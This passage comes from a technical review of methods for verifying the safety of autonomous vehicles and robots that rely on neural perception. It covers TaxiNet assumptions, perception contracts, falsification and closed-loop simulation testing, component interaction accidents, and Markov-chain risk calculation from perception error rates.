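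The algorithm needs a model of the controller and the aircraft with a finite number of states, but it doesn't need TaxiNet. In their simplest model, Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore divided the distance into three intervals (left, centre and right) and the heading into three (pointing left, straight and right), which gives nine possible estimates. They first gave the controller the true values and confirmed that the aircraft stayed safe, to rule out faults unrelated to perception. Then they allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, and the algorithm starts from that version of the model.

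1. It marks every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far as an error.
2. It hides everything except the data at the interface, which are the true values and the estimates.
3. It works backwards from the errors. If a state leads to an error through a step that perception cannot prevent, it marks that state as an error too.
4. It merges states that look the same from the interface. If any of them is an error, the merged state counts as an error.
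5. It deletes the errors and all steps that lead to them.

The remaining states and steps describe every permitted sequence of true values and estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this the weakest assumption because it excludes no sequence unnecessarily. In the model, the aircraft is safe if and only if its perception module satisfies this assumption.

The system usually doesn't know its true position during taxiing, which is why it needs TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also generated an assumption about the estimates alone, which can run on the aircraft as a monitor. This assumption is stricter because, without the true position, it has to exclude some harmless sequences. It has 7 states, while the model of controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 distance intervals instead of three, the model grew to 92,709 states and the assumption to 301, and the calculation took 82 s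 on a laptop.

Even the assumption with 7 states restricts the order of the estimates. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and points straight ahead, but TaxiNet estimates that it is left of the centre. The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft to the right side of the taxiway, pointing right. If TaxiNet repeats the estimate, the controller turns right again and, in this coarse model, the aircraft exceeds the permitted angle. The assumption therefore permits the first estimate but excludes the second.

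Testers often have single labelled images but no sequences, so Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted requirements that apply to one image at a time. For example, if the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the centre line and points more than 11.66° to the right, it has to turn left. The requirement accepts three of the nine possible estimates because all three make the controller turn left, although only one is correct.

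This makes a large difference to TaxiNet's score. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured its error rates on 11,108 images. If errors in distance and heading are independent, as their model assumes, these rates imply that when the aircraft is in this position, TaxiNet puts both values in the correct interval 31% of the time and gives one of the three acceptable estimates 74% of the time. An ordinary accuracy test would count the acceptable but incorrect estimates as errors, although they don't affect the aircraft.

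But the assumption permits no exceptions, and by the same rates about a quarter of TaxiNet's estimates in this position are unacceptable, so the second premise of the rule is false for this network. In a probabilistic analysis in the same paper, both versions of the network examined would almost certainly break the assumption on a long enough run. Even for a much better network, a formal proof of the second premise is infeasible, according to the paper, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the surroundings precisely.

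### Perception contracts

A lane-keeping car steers by continuous amounts, so a model with a few dozen states fits it poorly. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from an invariant, a condition that is true initially and stays true after every step. One example is that the car's distance from the lane centre never grows. Engineers choose an invariant that rules out unsafe states and first prove that the system maintains it with perfect perception.

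A perception contract is a set of pairs, each consisting of a true value and an estimate. A pair belongs to the contract only if the system still maintains the invariant when it acts on the estimate instead of the true value. The permitted error therefore depends on where the car is. A fairly large error does no harm when the car is in the middle of the lane and aligned with the road, but a much smaller one can be dangerous at the edge of the lane.

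A system with such a contract is safe if two conditions hold:

- Conformance: in every state the system can reach, the true value and perception's estimate form a pair that the contract permits.
- System safety: the system meets its safety requirement as long as every estimate is one that the contract permits.

These are the two premises of the assume-guarantee rule in another form. Engineers can prove system safety with standard tools, but they have to test conformance. Astorga and colleagues state that nobody can prove conformance, because there is no formal description of which images belong to which true position.

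A pair must be harmless at every speed and on every road surface that the model of the car allows. In one of the study's simulated images, the car is in the rightmost of three lanes and points towards the middle lane. The perception network detects only two lanes, so the car keeps its heading instead of steering right. This error breaks the invariant at higher speed but not at low speed. A test run only at low speed would therefore pass, whereas the contract rejects the estimate at both speeds.

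#### Learning a contract from images

Astorga and colleagues don't believe that people can write such contracts by hand, because a network's errors vary too much from one position to another. They instead alternate between two programs, a learner and a constraint solver. Both start with a set of pairs, each made up of the true position for an image and the network's estimate from that image. Only pairs with harmless estimates are included. The learner proposes a contract, written as a decision tree, that permits all these pairs. The solver then searches for a pair that the contract permits but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds it as a forbidden example and tries again. The loop ends when the solver finds no such pair.

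One contract from the study applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the lane centre and points 6° to 9° back towards it. Let $e_d$ be the error in the car's estimated offset from the centre, in metres, and $e_\psi$ the error in its estimated heading, in radians. Both are positive when the error would make the car steer away from the centre. If $e_d + e_\psi$ is below 0.163, the contract requires only

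$$e_\psi < 0.132,$$

which is about 7.6°. It permits sums between 0.163 and 0.415 if the estimate meets a further condition, and forbids anything larger. It has no lower limit on either error. Errors in the other direction would only make the car steer harder towards the centre, which is safe in this part of the lane. An average position error counts both directions alike.

Each contract of this kind applies to a single image. Astorga and colleagues leave contracts for sequences of frames to future work, so their method couldn't yet handle a planner that waits until an object has been tracked for a certain time.

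### Lane keeping and crop rows

Researchers first tested the idea in simulation on two vehicles that follow a line. One is a small electric car that drives at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide and uses a published network called LaneNet for perception. The other is a farm robot that drives at 0.2 m/s between rows of crops 0.76 m apart. The robot must not touch the plants. It must also not turn more than 30° from the direction of the rows, because its camera would then face the crops and perception would fail. Each vehicle's state consists of two coordinates and a heading.

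Hsieh, Li and colleagues used an earlier and simpler form of contract in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. They divided positions and headings into a grid. For each cell, they calculated the network's average estimate as a function of the true values, then found the largest circle of estimates around this average that was still safe. They measured conformance as the share of the network's estimates that fell inside the circle. With at least 300 images per cell, they could say with 90% confidence that a cell's true conformance was at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured figure.

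On the finest grid, conformance for the car was above 90% in several of the 160 cells. It was poor in two kinds of places. One was the edge of the lane with the car pointing outwards, where the network's errors were dangerous. Astorga and colleagues found the same weakness in their own images, where the network often failed in this position and the controller then steered the car off the road.

The other weak spot was the centre of the lane, where the car is safest but conformance was close to zero. The invariant required that the car's combined error in position and heading never grow, and when this error is almost zero, even a tiny mistake in perception makes it grow. Hsieh and colleagues then tried an invariant that only required the error to stay below a fixed limit, which removed the gap at the centre but not the gaps at the edges. Low conformance can therefore come from an overly strict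 invariant, and engineers have to check for this before they blame the network.

The farm robot produced a similar map. Its simulated fields contained corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two.

Decision trees fit the network's errors better than circles do. For the car at a constant speed, the circles covered on average 95% of the harmless estimates in regions where all training images were safe, but only 51% in regions where some were not. The decision trees of Astorga and colleagues covered practically all of them in both kinds of region, but took about a minute and a half of computing per region instead of five seconds. With a relaxed invariant and speeds from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, Astorga and colleagues found contracts for all 40 regions of the car's positions and headings, using 24,144 images. They also found contracts for all 25 of the farm robot's regions, using 7,733 images.

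They then checked the contracts on new images from 800 simulated drives and 400 simulated runs between crop rows. In the regions where all training images had been safe, the more detailed contracts correctly classified 99.89% of the car's estimates and 100% of the farm robot's as harmless or harmful. In the other regions the figures were 88.57% and 99.49%. These percentages measure how well the contracts sort new estimates and are not conformance figures, because correctly rejecting a harmful estimate also counts as a success.

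### Landing an aircraft and flying through gates

Lane keeping involves few variables and simple motion. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied contracts to two flying vehicles with more complicated dynamics, again in simulation but with the actual perception code. Hsieh and colleagues had fixed the lighting and the types of road, whereas Li and colleagues wanted to find the conditions in which the vehicle is safe.

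Their algorithm begins with a wide range of conditions and starting positions. It fits a contract to sampled images and calculates every state the vehicle could reach if its estimates stayed within the contract. If all those states meet the safety requirement, the algorithm stops. If only some do, it divides the starting positions into smaller sets, removes conditions in which the estimates are poor, fits a new contract and repeats the calculation. If at some moment every reachable state is unsafe, it reports the starting positions and conditions as a counterexample.

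| | Landing aircraft | Drone flying through gates |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Perception module | A network finds key points on the runway, and geometry gives the aircraft's position | A filter compares camera images with a model of the room |
| Conditions varied | Brightness, angle of the sun | Fog, brightness |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Measured conformance | 92.4% | 72.4% |
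| Simulated runs in the conditions found safe | 30 of 30 met the requirement | 20 of 20 met the requirement |
| Simulated runs in the excluded conditions | 8 of 10 broke the requirement | 19 of 20 broke the requirement |

The aircraft had to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes on its way down to the runway. On the simulator's scale, where 1.0 is normal brightness, the algorithm excluded many conditions with a brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. Li and colleagues hadn't expected it to also exclude a brightness of 0.95 to 1.1 when the sun was at 14° to 23° to the runway. The landing was not provably safe there because the glare made the runway so bright that the network couldn't find its key points. At a brightness of 0.4 to 0.6, sunlight from the same angle made up for the weak light, and the landing was provably safe.

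A tester who varied brightness and sun angle one at a time could easily have missed both results. Engineers can use such results to set the operational design domain, for instance by ruling out landings towards a low sun.

With a wider set of starting positions, including altitudes from 100 to 140 m instead of 118 to 122 m, the algorithm returned a counterexample. All 30 simulated landings from the positions and lighting conditions it identified broke the requirement.

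For the drone, the algorithm found that a range of conditions around clear air and bright light was safe. The drone started within a box only 2 cm wide in each direction, so the result is weak evidence about other approaches to the gates.

### Measured conformance and the proof

The proof of system safety requires the contract to permit every estimate. Li and colleagues found that the contract permitted 92.4% of estimates for the aircraft and 72.4% for the drone, so the theorem, taken literally, doesn't apply to either vehicle.

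In a further test of 30 simulated landings under conditions found safe, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, or 14 per landing on average. One of the 30 aircraft left the range of states that the algorithm had calculated, though it still met the safety requirement. The aircraft therefore usually tolerated a few bad estimates, but the proof does not guarantee this, because it covers only flights without any. The conformance figure also does not measure the size of the violations, so an estimate that misses the permitted range by a centimetre lowers it as much as one that misses by 50 m.

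Without the theorem, the 30 successful landings are ordinary test results. They show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate in those conditions is at most 9.5%. For the drone's 20 flights, the upper bound is about 14%.

Collecting more images can make the measured conformance more certain, but it can't raise it. Li and colleagues use the following bound, where $\hat p$ is the conformance measured on $n$ images and $p$ is the true conformance for images from the same source. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

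$$p \ge \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1\%$, reducing the last term to one percentage point takes about 34,500 images, and reducing it to a tenth of a point takes about 3.5 million. Strictly, the bound applies only to a contract that engineers fixed before they drew the images. The algorithm fits the contract to the same images it uses to calculate conformance, so the result may be slightly too high. With the 40,000 images used for the aircraft, the effect is probably small.

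A more serious limit, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the bound applies only to images drawn in the same way as the sampled ones. Their landing contract covers the brightness and sun angles they simulated, but a dirty lens or worn runway markings could cause errors that did not occur on any of the 40,000 images. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading conformance as the probability that the whole system is safe. That reading would require knowing how the sampled states and conditions relate to those the vehicle will meet.

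Engineers could raise conformance by loosening the contract. A contract that permitted any estimate would have 100% conformance, but nobody could prove a vehicle safe under it. Li and colleagues chose a target of only 70% for the drone because its perception module was so sensitive to the conditions. A vehicle that needs both high conformance and a proof of safety needs either better perception or a controller that tolerates larger errors.

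Even the half that engineers can prove has gaps. The proofs cover simplified equations of motion, not the real vehicle. In the lane-keeping study, rounding errors sometimes led the solver to return only false counterexamples. Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract as safe in these cases, though they acknowledge that they had not technically proved it.

### The reply from those who favour contracts

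Advocates of contracts accept that they can't prove a perception module conforms to its contract, but argue that the contract lets them test the module against a need of the whole system. If a network misjudges the car's heading by 5°, a tester needs the contract to tell whether that error is acceptable. Every labelled image then gives a clear pass or fail, and the proof of safety doesn't hold for estimates that fail. Testers can also focus their tests, for example by generating images that are likely to break the contract or by collecting more data in the positions where it permits the least error.

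The landing study supports this reply. It found that glare at nearly normal brightness was a problem, and most of the 10 simulated landings in the excluded conditions failed. The sample is too small to be certain of the failure rate, but the algorithm was clearly not excluding harmless conditions at random. The TaxiNet figures also support the reply, since an ordinary accuracy test would have counted many harmless estimates as errors.

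The reply makes the contract a better test criterion but doesn't restore the proof. The case for the real vehicle's safety then depends on how well the test images represent the conditions it will meet. An engineer can claim that the aircraft lands safely if perception conforms, and that perception conformed on 92.4% of a stated set of images, but neither claim gives the share of landings that will be safe.

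Engineers already use contracts in design as well as in testing. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses the single-image requirements to help work out what to require of the network. Li and colleagues cite work in which engineers used a perception contract to help design a controller that lands a drone safely on a pad. They adapted the controller to perception errors instead of waiting for a network without errors.

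## The case for judging only the complete system

A contract between perception and planning covers only what the engineers who wrote it thought of. They will list distances, delays and missed detections, but may well forget how far the vehicle's nose dips when it brakes. In the failure modelled on Caltech's Alice, that dip hid the waiting cars from the vehicle's lidars.

Some engineers argue for judging only the complete robot, because they regard safety as a property of the whole system in its surroundings, not of any single module. A planner that passes reported pedestrians at a distance of 1 m may be harmless with an accurate detector and dangerous with one that misplaces people by 1 m. Since the planner is the same in both robots, testing it alone cannot show which robot is dangerous. On this view, the evidence has to come from running all the modules together and checking what the robot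 does.

### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has collected accidents in which no component failed. One of her examples in *Engineering a Safer World* is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999. The probe's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. But the software engineers had been told that such signals meant the probe had landed, so their software switched off the descent engines, and the probe crashed.

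Leveson calls the loss of the probe a component interaction accident. By her definition, a component fails only if it doesn't meet its requirements, so a car's brakes have not failed if the driver applies them too late. The probe's legs and software both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have saved it.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that such accidents are becoming more common, mainly because of software. Software doesn't wear out, but it causes losses when it does what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it.

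Leveson wants engineers to analyse the whole system from the start and derive each part's requirements from that analysis, rather than rely on a big test at the end. She considers it infeasible to assure the safety of a complex system after it is finished, when changes are expensive and the pressure not to find serious problems is high. She cites the British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. According to the accident report, the people responsible for its safety assessment had concentrated on showing that it was safe instead of looking for unsafe features.

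The lander is also a less clear argument against contracts than it seems. The noise was expected, so a contract for the legs could have mentioned it. Comparing that contract on paper with the software's assumption that a signal always means touchdown would have exposed the error. Testing the software with real legs would have exposed it too, but only if the legs unfolded during the test.

Aviation regulators already judge whole systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes and engines, not their components. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems?*, explains why. Engineers can usually predict how a system will behave from the behaviour of its parts, and "most of the time" is good enough for a laptop that occasionally locks up. Safety has to hold all the time. When it doesn't, investigators generally find an interaction that nobody expected, so regulators examine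 the parts in the specific system that will contain them. (An engine is itself part of an aircraft, so even this rule has an exception.)

Rushby wrote in 2011 that it was generally infeasible at the time to guarantee a system's safety from evidence about its components, but he set out a research programme to change that. He distinguishes interactions along a path nobody knew about from unexpected behaviour along a known path. Aircraft designers block unknown paths inside the computer by partitioning, which gives each function its own protected share of memory, processor time and network access. For known paths, Rushby suggests monitors and assume-guarantee proofs. A detector that reports a wrong distance to the planner is a problem on a known path. Alice's problem arose along an unknown path, from the brakes through the tilting vehicle to the lidars, which partitioning a computer can't block.

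One of Rushby's examples is encouraging for advocates of contracts. Many safety-critical systems use two identical processors that perform the same calculation, with a checker that shuts the pair down if the results differ. Rushby used an automated tool to search an abstract model of this design for forgotten assumptions. The tool found a case in which both processors work correctly but receive different wrong inputs that happen to give the same wrong result. The checker finds no difference and passes the result on. Designers can remove this case by having the checker compare the inputs as well. The search needed only an abstract model, so it could be done long before there was a complete system to test.

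### A theorem about combining safe parts

In March 2026, Spera, in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, published a theorem that seems to settle the question in favour of judging the whole. Spera models a system as a set of capabilities, plus rules about which capabilities together produce another one. The smallest example has two harmless capabilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, a forbidden capability $f$, and one rule:

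$$\{u_1, u_2\} \rightarrow \{f\}.$$

Let $\text{cl}(A)$ be everything a system can reach by applying the rules to a starting set $A$. Then

$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}.$$

A system with only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ can never reach $f$, but a system with both can. Spera concludes that engineers who validate components one by one and then combine them have no formal guarantee that the result is safe.

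The warehouse robot fits this pattern. Let $u_1$ be "overstate the clearance by 0.30 m", $u_2$ be "approach until the reported clearance is 0.40 m", and $f$ be "come closer than 0.40 m to the worker". Together, $u_1$ and $u_2$ bring the robot to within 0.10 m of the worker.

But the danger in this example depends on the numbers. If the robot stopped at a reported clearance of 0.80 m, the same perception error would be harmless. Spera's model has no distances, delays or error sizes. A system either has a capability or lacks it, and it never loses one it has. An engineer could define a separate capability for every error size and stopping distance, but would then have to work out which combinations are dangerous before writing the rules. The theorem takes the rules as given, so it leaves out this step, which is the hard part for a robot.

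Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is already known from logic programming and other fields, and presents its application to AI agents as the new contribution. The data come from 900 recorded sequences of software tool calls, none of which involved a robot. Of these sequences, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Spera also declares a provisional patent on the methods.

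The theorem shows that two modules can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone, which counts against teams that test perception and planning separately and never compare the two. Advocates of contracts don't assume that safe modules are safe together. Their proof also requires the two contracts to match, and where engineers have proved that, the theorem doesn't apply. Rather than testing the complete system, Spera proposes calculating the smallest dangerous combinations of capabilities in advance and checking that the combined set contains none of them.

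### Searching for a failure

Nobody can run a complete robot in every situation, so testers need a way to choose which situations to try. One way is falsification, a directed search for a simulated run in which the system breaks a stated safety property. The search space is enormous when the robot has a camera. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) reduces it by temporarily replacing the perception network with two imaginary ones.

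1. They simulate the car with a perfect classifier, which is right about every image, and record the starting speeds and distances from which the car stays safe.
2. They repeat the simulation with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. They keep only the starts that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one.
4. They generate images for these starts, run the real network on them without the car, and collect the images it misclassifies.
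5. They replay the misclassifications in the complete simulated car. If it crashes, they have a counterexample.

If the system is unsafe from a starting state even with the perfect classifier, the fault lies outside perception. If it is safe from a starting state with either the perfect classifier or the network, the method treats the network's errors there as irrelevant.

The method therefore uses the division into modules to choose where to search, but whether an error matters depends only on how the complete car behaves. Searching this way saves a lot of computing, because step 4 needs only the network. Dreossi and colleagues also vary only a few meaningful features of a road scene, such as the position of the car ahead and the brightness, rather than searching all possible pixel values. They spread their samples evenly over the possible values of these features.

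A real network is right in some frames and wrong in others, and this mixture can be more dangerous than either of the two imaginary classifiers. For example, a car waiting at a green light with traffic behind it drives off safely if its perception is perfect, and stays where it is if perception constantly reports a false obstacle ahead. If the false obstacle comes and goes, the car sets off and then brakes hard in front of the vehicle behind. Step 3 would discard this starting state because the car is safe with both imaginary classifiers.

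### The emergency-braking experiments

Dreossi and colleagues first tried the method on a simulation in which a car with automatic emergency braking approached a stationary vehicle. The starting speed ranged from 0 to 40 mph and the distance from 0 to 60 m. Radar measured distances up to 30 m. The car relied on a camera and an image classifier to detect a vehicle ahead only beyond that range, so the search could skip all starts closer than 30 m.

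Dreossi and colleagues examined two classifiers, AlexNet from 2012 and Inception-v3 from 2015, both trained on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled pictures. Both classifiers are now outdated, so their error rates don't apply to current detectors. The researchers sampled 1,000 combinations of the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road and recognise those in one of the two lanes.

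They then replayed candidate failures with AlexNet in the complete simulated car.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | No collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | No collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | No collision |

For two of the collisions, the researchers moved the other vehicle sideways to a position where they expected AlexNet to recognise it. At the same speed and distance, the car now avoided it. This is good evidence that AlexNet's failure to recognise the vehicle caused the crashes.

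Inception-v3 recognised more of the vehicles, but the search found an isolated error in a region where the network was otherwise right. The vehicle it missed was 4.88 m away, well within the radar's range, so the error did not affect the car.

In another experiment, Dreossi and colleagues trained their own small network to detect cows on the road. It reached 95% accuracy on its validation images. They skipped the two imaginary classifiers, looked directly for images that the network misclassified, and ran some simulations with them. The car hit the cow in most of these simulations, but they don't say how many.

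### Closed-loop tests with current driving software

Newer studies run complete driving systems, and *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of simulator matters. The study tested Autoware Mini, a compact relative of Autoware that drives an experimental Lexus at the University of Tartu. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, and the car fails if it comes within 1 m of the pedestrian while moving. In another, a slower vehicle cuts in from the next lane.

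Sorokin and colleagues used two simulators. The simple one gives the planner the true positions of all obstacles and models the car's motion with a few equations. The detailed one, CARLA, generates lidar data for the real perception software and models the car's physics more fully. The search program starts with a varied set of scenarios, keeps those that come closest to a failure, and combines and alters them to create the next set. The researchers confirmed every failure in the detailed simulator. The figures below are averages over six searches of 3 hours (pedestrian) or 2.5 hours (cut-in).

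| Search | Pedestrian: tests | Pedestrian: confirmed failures | Cut-in: tests | Cut-in: confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 663 | 17 | 613 | 0 |
| Detailed simulator only | 360 | 76 | 320 | 129 |
| Both, chosen for each scenario | 410 | 247 | 305 | 177 |

With the simple simulator alone, the search ran nearly twice as many tests and found almost nothing. The true object lists may explain part of the difference, but the simulators also model the car's motion differently.

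The mixed search uses a program that predicts from a scenario's parameters whether both simulators would give the same verdict. If its confidence that they would is high, the search runs the scenario in the simple simulator. This learned choice mattered less than it appears from the table. Choosing the simulator at random also worked well, and on Autoware Mini the learned choice found only 17% more failures than random choice did. The learned choice also missed failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of pedestrian scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one.

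They also ran 592 scenarios in both simulators, including some for a second driving system, FrenetiX. The two simulators' results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but mostly on harmless ones. Only 1.7% of all scenarios produced a failure in both simulators. According to the study's text, the simple simulator missed failures more often than it raised false alarms, but the precision and recall in a footnote imply the opposite. Either way, the simple simulator caught at most about a quarter of the failures that appeared in the detailed one.

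Testers can also keep the simulation simple and add perception errors to the true object list. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this in 9,661 simulated crossings of an intersection without traffic lights and ran another 8,695 without errors for comparison. The car had to find a gap between five vehicles that had the right of way.

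Missed vehicles, false vehicles, blind regions, rotated positions and delays all made collisions significantly more likely. Distance errors did not, although they reduced the smallest distance between the car and other vehicles. This is surprising, because the distance errors were very large. In each run, all crossing vehicles, which started about 270 m from the intersection, appeared closer or farther away by the same random percentage, up to 100%. The delays were 0.29 s or 0.58 s, in which a vehicle at its top speed of 15 m/s moves less than 9 m. Measured by average position error, the distance errors would have seemed far worse than the delays.

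The result comes from one intersection and one controller, so it doesn't establish a general ranking of errors, but it supports the claim that the size of a perception error is a poor predictor of its consequences. Nascimento and colleagues chose the errors themselves, so their runs can't show which errors a real perception module would make.

Closed-loop tests also work on systems that have no internal interface for a contract to specify. An end-to-end driving system may have no object list between perception and planning, but a tester can still judge how it steers and brakes. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, applied the same search to end-to-end and modular systems in CARLA.

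### Rare failures

To show with 95% confidence that a robotaxi hits a pedestrian in no more than one of every million crossings, testers need about 3 million crossings without a collision. The detailed pedestrian tests by Sorokin and colleagues took about 30 s each. At that speed, one computer would need almost three years to test a single kind of crossing. Many computers can share the work, but each change to the software may mean starting again.

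Advocates of whole-system testing reply that testers don't have to wait for rare failures to occur by chance. Naziri and Stocco look for near misses and then try small variations of them. Their search exposed 129% more failures than a random one and was about 2.5 times as fast. Simplifying the system also makes tests faster. In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025), a full drone simulation took more than 24 s to reach a known fault. A reduced model that kept only the behaviour relevant to one safety property took less than half a second per run.

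A search of this kind finds faults that engineers can fix, but it can't by itself measure how often the robot will fail. The program kept steering towards failures, so 60% of the tests in the mixed search with the pedestrian were failures. These 247 failures don't each represent a separate fault. When Sorokin and colleagues sorted the failures into groups of similar cases, the mixed search covered 94% of the groups and the detailed simulator alone covered 60%, but the mixed search's failures were spread less evenly across the groups.

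The search may also produce situations that could never happen, such as a pedestrian moving in a way no person can. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes the central challenge for these methods as balancing finding failures with keeping scenarios physically plausible.

### Simulated and real surroundings

A simulated robot can only fail in ways that its simulator can reproduce. Simple simulators often model a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel and moved on a flat surface. Such a car can't pitch forward when it brakes, so Alice would have passed its test at the intersection. To reproduce the failure, a simulator must model both the vehicle's tilt and its effect on the lidar data, and someone has to realise that this matters. Whole-system testers thus face a version of the problem they point out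 in contracts, because the people who build a simulator can also leave out something important.

Many researchers acknowledge this limit. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), for example, describes a method that alters the true state of the traffic instead of simulating sensors, and the method isn't meant to replace tests in a detailed simulator. Even a detailed simulator only approximates the road. Sorokin and colleagues used CARLA, not the Lexus, to confirm the failures they found, so some may not occur on a road, and a road may produce others that CARLA can't.

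Testing the real vehicle as well avoids having to guess which physical effects matter, because the sensors, brakes and weather are all real. But dangerous situations are rare on the road, and testers can't deliberately create the worst ones in traffic. Uber was testing its complete system in real surroundings when its car killed the woman in Tempe.

### Tests without a failure

If a search finds no failure, the system may be safe, or the search may have looked in the wrong places. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports that Apollo, an open-source driving system, drove safely in three simulated scenarios based on recorded highway traffic. Three runs are enough to demonstrate a set of testing tools, which was the paper's aim, but they are very weak evidence that Apollo is safe. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, three successes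 would rule out only failure rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

Dreossi and colleagues accept that their method can't prove a system correct, but they suggest a way to turn it into a proof. Engineers would have to prove, not just simulate, which starting conditions are safe for the car with a perfect classifier and which are safe with one that is always wrong. They would then have to cover the whole region in between systematically instead of sampling it. That would again mean reasoning about the car and its network separately and joining the results, as advocates of contracts do.

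## The case for calculating system risk from perception error rates

At one position on the taxiway, about a quarter of TaxiNet's estimates break its contract. Nobody can work out from the contract alone how often these errors would make the aircraft leave the taxiway. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that contracts in general can't quantify a system's safety once perception breaks them. Tests of the complete aircraft can measure how often it fails, but they may take thousands or millions of runs if failures are rare.

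Engineers who favour risk calculation assume perception will make mistakes. They measure how often it makes each mistake in each situation, then calculate how often the whole robot will break its safety requirement. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues argue in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that engineers should accept imperfect components and quantify their combined effect. For example, they would replace the rule that a control task never misses its deadline with a limit on how far missed deadlines and estimation errors together can push the system from its ideal trajectory.

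The calculation needs a perception error model, a simple stand-in for the sensor and the network that reproduces their errors. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, write it as

$$\text{PEM}(W) = W + \varepsilon,$$

where $W$ is the true state of the world and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Engineers then need only the statistics of $\varepsilon$, not a model of the camera or the network.

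### Two planners with the same detector

Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian with probability 0.9 in each frame, independently of the other frames, and the car has three frames in which to start braking. One planner brakes after a single detection. It fails only if the detector misses the pedestrian three times, so it succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.1^3 = 0.999.$$

A more cautious planner waits for two detections in succession. It succeeds if the detector finds the pedestrian in all three frames, in the first two only, or in the last two only:

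$$0.9^3 + 2 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.891.$$

The detector's recall is 90% in both cars, but the second car fails 109 times as often. Its planner fails whenever the detector misses the middle frame, so the detector would need a recall of about 99.9% for the second car to match the first car's failure rate.

The cautious planner does brake needlessly less often. If a false pedestrian appears in 1% of frames, again independently, it brakes needlessly in 0.02% of three-frame periods, compared with 3% for the first planner. A perception score alone can't show which planner is better, because that depends on how much harm each kind of failure does.

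### From counts to a probability

Real planners respond to more than one object, and their commands change what happens next, so engineers need a systematic way to do this calculation. The usual method has five steps.

1. Divide the robot's possible states into a finite number of cells, such as three distances and three headings for a taxiing aircraft.
2. Run the network on labelled images from each cell and count its estimates in a confusion matrix.
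3. Divide each count by the number of images from that cell. This gives the probability of each estimate in each true state.
4. For every state and estimate, look up the controller's command and work out where it takes the robot. Add up the probabilities of all estimates that lead to the same next state.
5. Mark the unsafe states and calculate the probability of reaching one.

Let $\alpha(s)(y)$ be the probability of estimate $y$ in state $s$, $g(y)$ the controller's command, and $f(s,u)$ the state to which command $u$ takes the robot. Step 4 then gives the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ as

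$$P(s,s') = \sum_{y\,:\,f(s,\,g(y))\,=\,s'} \alpha(s)(y).$$

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Programs called probabilistic model checkers carry out step 5. Two common ones are Storm and PRISM, which is unrelated to the planning benchmark of the same name.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applied this method to TaxiNet, using separate confusion matrices for distance and heading. The coarse model by Păsăreanu and colleagues contains the following rates.

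| True state | Estimated left | Estimated centre or straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the centre line | 31.9% | 68.1% | 0% |
| On the centre line | 0.2% | 96.2% | 3.6% |
| Right of the centre line | 0% | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Pointing left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Pointing straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Pointing right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

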